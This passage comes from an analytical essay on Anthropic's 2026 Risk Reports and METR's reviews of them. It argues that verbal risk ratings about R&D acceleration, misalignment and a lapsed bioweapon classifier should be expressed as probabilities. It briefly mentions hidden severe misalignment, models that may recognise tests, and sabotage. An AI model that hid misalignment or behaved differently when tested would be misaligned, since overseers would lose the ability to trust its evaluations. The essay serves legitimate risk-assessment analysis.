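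| August, Anthropic | Saturated tests and signs of faster research | AI has not yet doubled the pace of progress | Risk "low", threshold not met |
| 5 November, METR | Anthropic's public and private reports, and other internal data | Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July | Agrees that the risk was low |
| 10 November, Anthropic | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Progress meets the policy's definition of a doubling | Threshold met |

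The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates each of four risks as low or very low and concludes that Anthropic's work passes a societal cost-benefit test. That conclusion is hard to check, because a "low" probability of catastrophe could be one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the rating partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a key field.

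The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a report would have been. Suppose the prior probability that Opus 4.6 could automate a key field was 10 percent. If there was an 80 percent chance that people would have publicly reported this capability, the absence of a report lowers the probability that it exists to 2 percent. If the chance of a report was only 30 percent, the probability falls to 7 percent. METR's executive summary doesn't give such figures.

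### How close to a doubling?

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests were saturated by August. It describes the rating for automated R&D as staying at "low", although Anthropic's February rating was "very low".

Anthropic had meanwhile revised the threshold itself. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. AI must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

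Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic also admitted that it might plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

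A probability would have been more informative still. Suppose the true factor has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.97 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in its logarithm, or an error of about 20 percent either way. The probability that it exceeds 2 is then 47 percent. The estimate was probably too high, and if the median is 1.8 instead, the probability is 30 percent. Readers of the public sentence could easily have thought the probability was close to zero.

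METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the AI models of mid-July was low but calls it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's wider assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November.

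### The threshold statement

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the documents for its planned share sale, and Zinner compares three versions of them. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

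One day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of Anthropic's research. The policy sensibly allows expectations to count, since benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished.

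Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or how probable a doubling must be before it counts as expected. It had also redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. The change from "not met" to "met" could therefore reflect a large change in the evidence, a small change that moved the estimate past 2, or the use of expectations instead of observations.

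The decision that followed is also vague, since Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner describes plans to record critical AI development work and to use AI to check it for security threats and for misconduct by people or AI systems. Anthropic's policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following them alone. None of these steps seems to have involved an explicit probability model, although the factor of 2 is a numerical threshold.

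### Combining verbal claims about misalignment

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February, the corresponding section was about sabotage and rested on four main claims. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) renames the section and makes eight claims. Because the argument changed along with the rating, the two ratings don't measure exactly the same thing.

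One of the August claims is that severe misalignment present in all situations, but unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Anthropic cites four lines of evidence for this. It judges that its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", and that its experiments with deliberately harmful training and the particular training its models received each make it "somewhat unlikely".

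The strength of the combined claim depends on how much these lines of evidence overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means odds of 1 to 4, "somewhat unlikely" means 1 to 2, and each line of evidence alone would shift even odds to the odds it is assigned. If all four are independent, the combined odds are 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1 to 64, which is a probability of 1.5 percent. If they all depend on the same assumption, for instance that the models don't recognise tests, the combined probability could be as high as 20 percent. To build a Bayesian network, Anthropic would have to state how the lines of evidence depend on one another.

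*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) provides a fairly light outside check on that section. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic did not redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### A safeguard that was not running

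Anthropic also revised its view of past risk after discovering that the classifiers meant to stop its AI from helping to make biological weapons had not covered some contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that the gap affected 133 million chats. Anthropic did not know about the gap in February, when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The blog post on the August report calls the revision a retroactive downgrade.

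A nuclear analyst would treat the gap like a generator that had failed without anyone noticing. The number of chats gives the exposure, but to calculate how much risk the gap added, Anthropic would also need to estimate how often contractors ask for dangerous help and how often the classifiers would have blocked those requests.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls some of Anthropic's disclosures alarming but became moderately more positive overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them. His reasoning is Bayesian, though without numbers, since he compares what Anthropic disclosed with what he expected it to disclose. He adds the condition that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst of it.

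### Numbers in other developers' policies

Some other developers have published numbers, but the examples Jackson and colleagues found are thresholds, which don't give the probability of each step from an AI system's abilities to a harm. Anthropic's February report has one figure of a different kind. Anthropic treats sabotage as a priority partly because it might raise the probability of a global catastrophe by half, but the report doesn't estimate the probability of either.

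Developers may have quantified risk pathways in work that outsiders cannot see. Under the Code, the AI Office receives Model Reports with almost no redactions, while the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks (10.2).

### The five questions

Developers can add evidence anywhere in a prose report, including evidence that no modeller would have thought to include in a model. This flexibility makes it hard to notice when a developer has left something out.

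Neither the Code nor Anthropic's policy requires developers to state a likelihood. The conditions that signatories list under Measure 7.2 come closest, because they identify in advance some of the evidence that would undermine the assessment, but signatories don't have to state how far that evidence should move the estimate.

People can reason from an observed harm back to its causes, and the Code requires a root cause analysis after a serious incident. But if a developer revises its view of one cause, no calculation ensures that it also updates its estimates of the other risks that depend on that cause.

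The structure of the argument is easy to change. Anthropic, for example, replaced four claims with eight. After such a change, an outsider has trouble telling how much of a new rating comes from new evidence and how much from the new argument.

Anthropic's stated assessment changed after new evidence, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and from "not met" to "met" in November. Most of the formal models in the earlier sections have not been updated in this way. Anthropic's statements are public, but only people with access to the private figures can judge whether the evidence justified the change.
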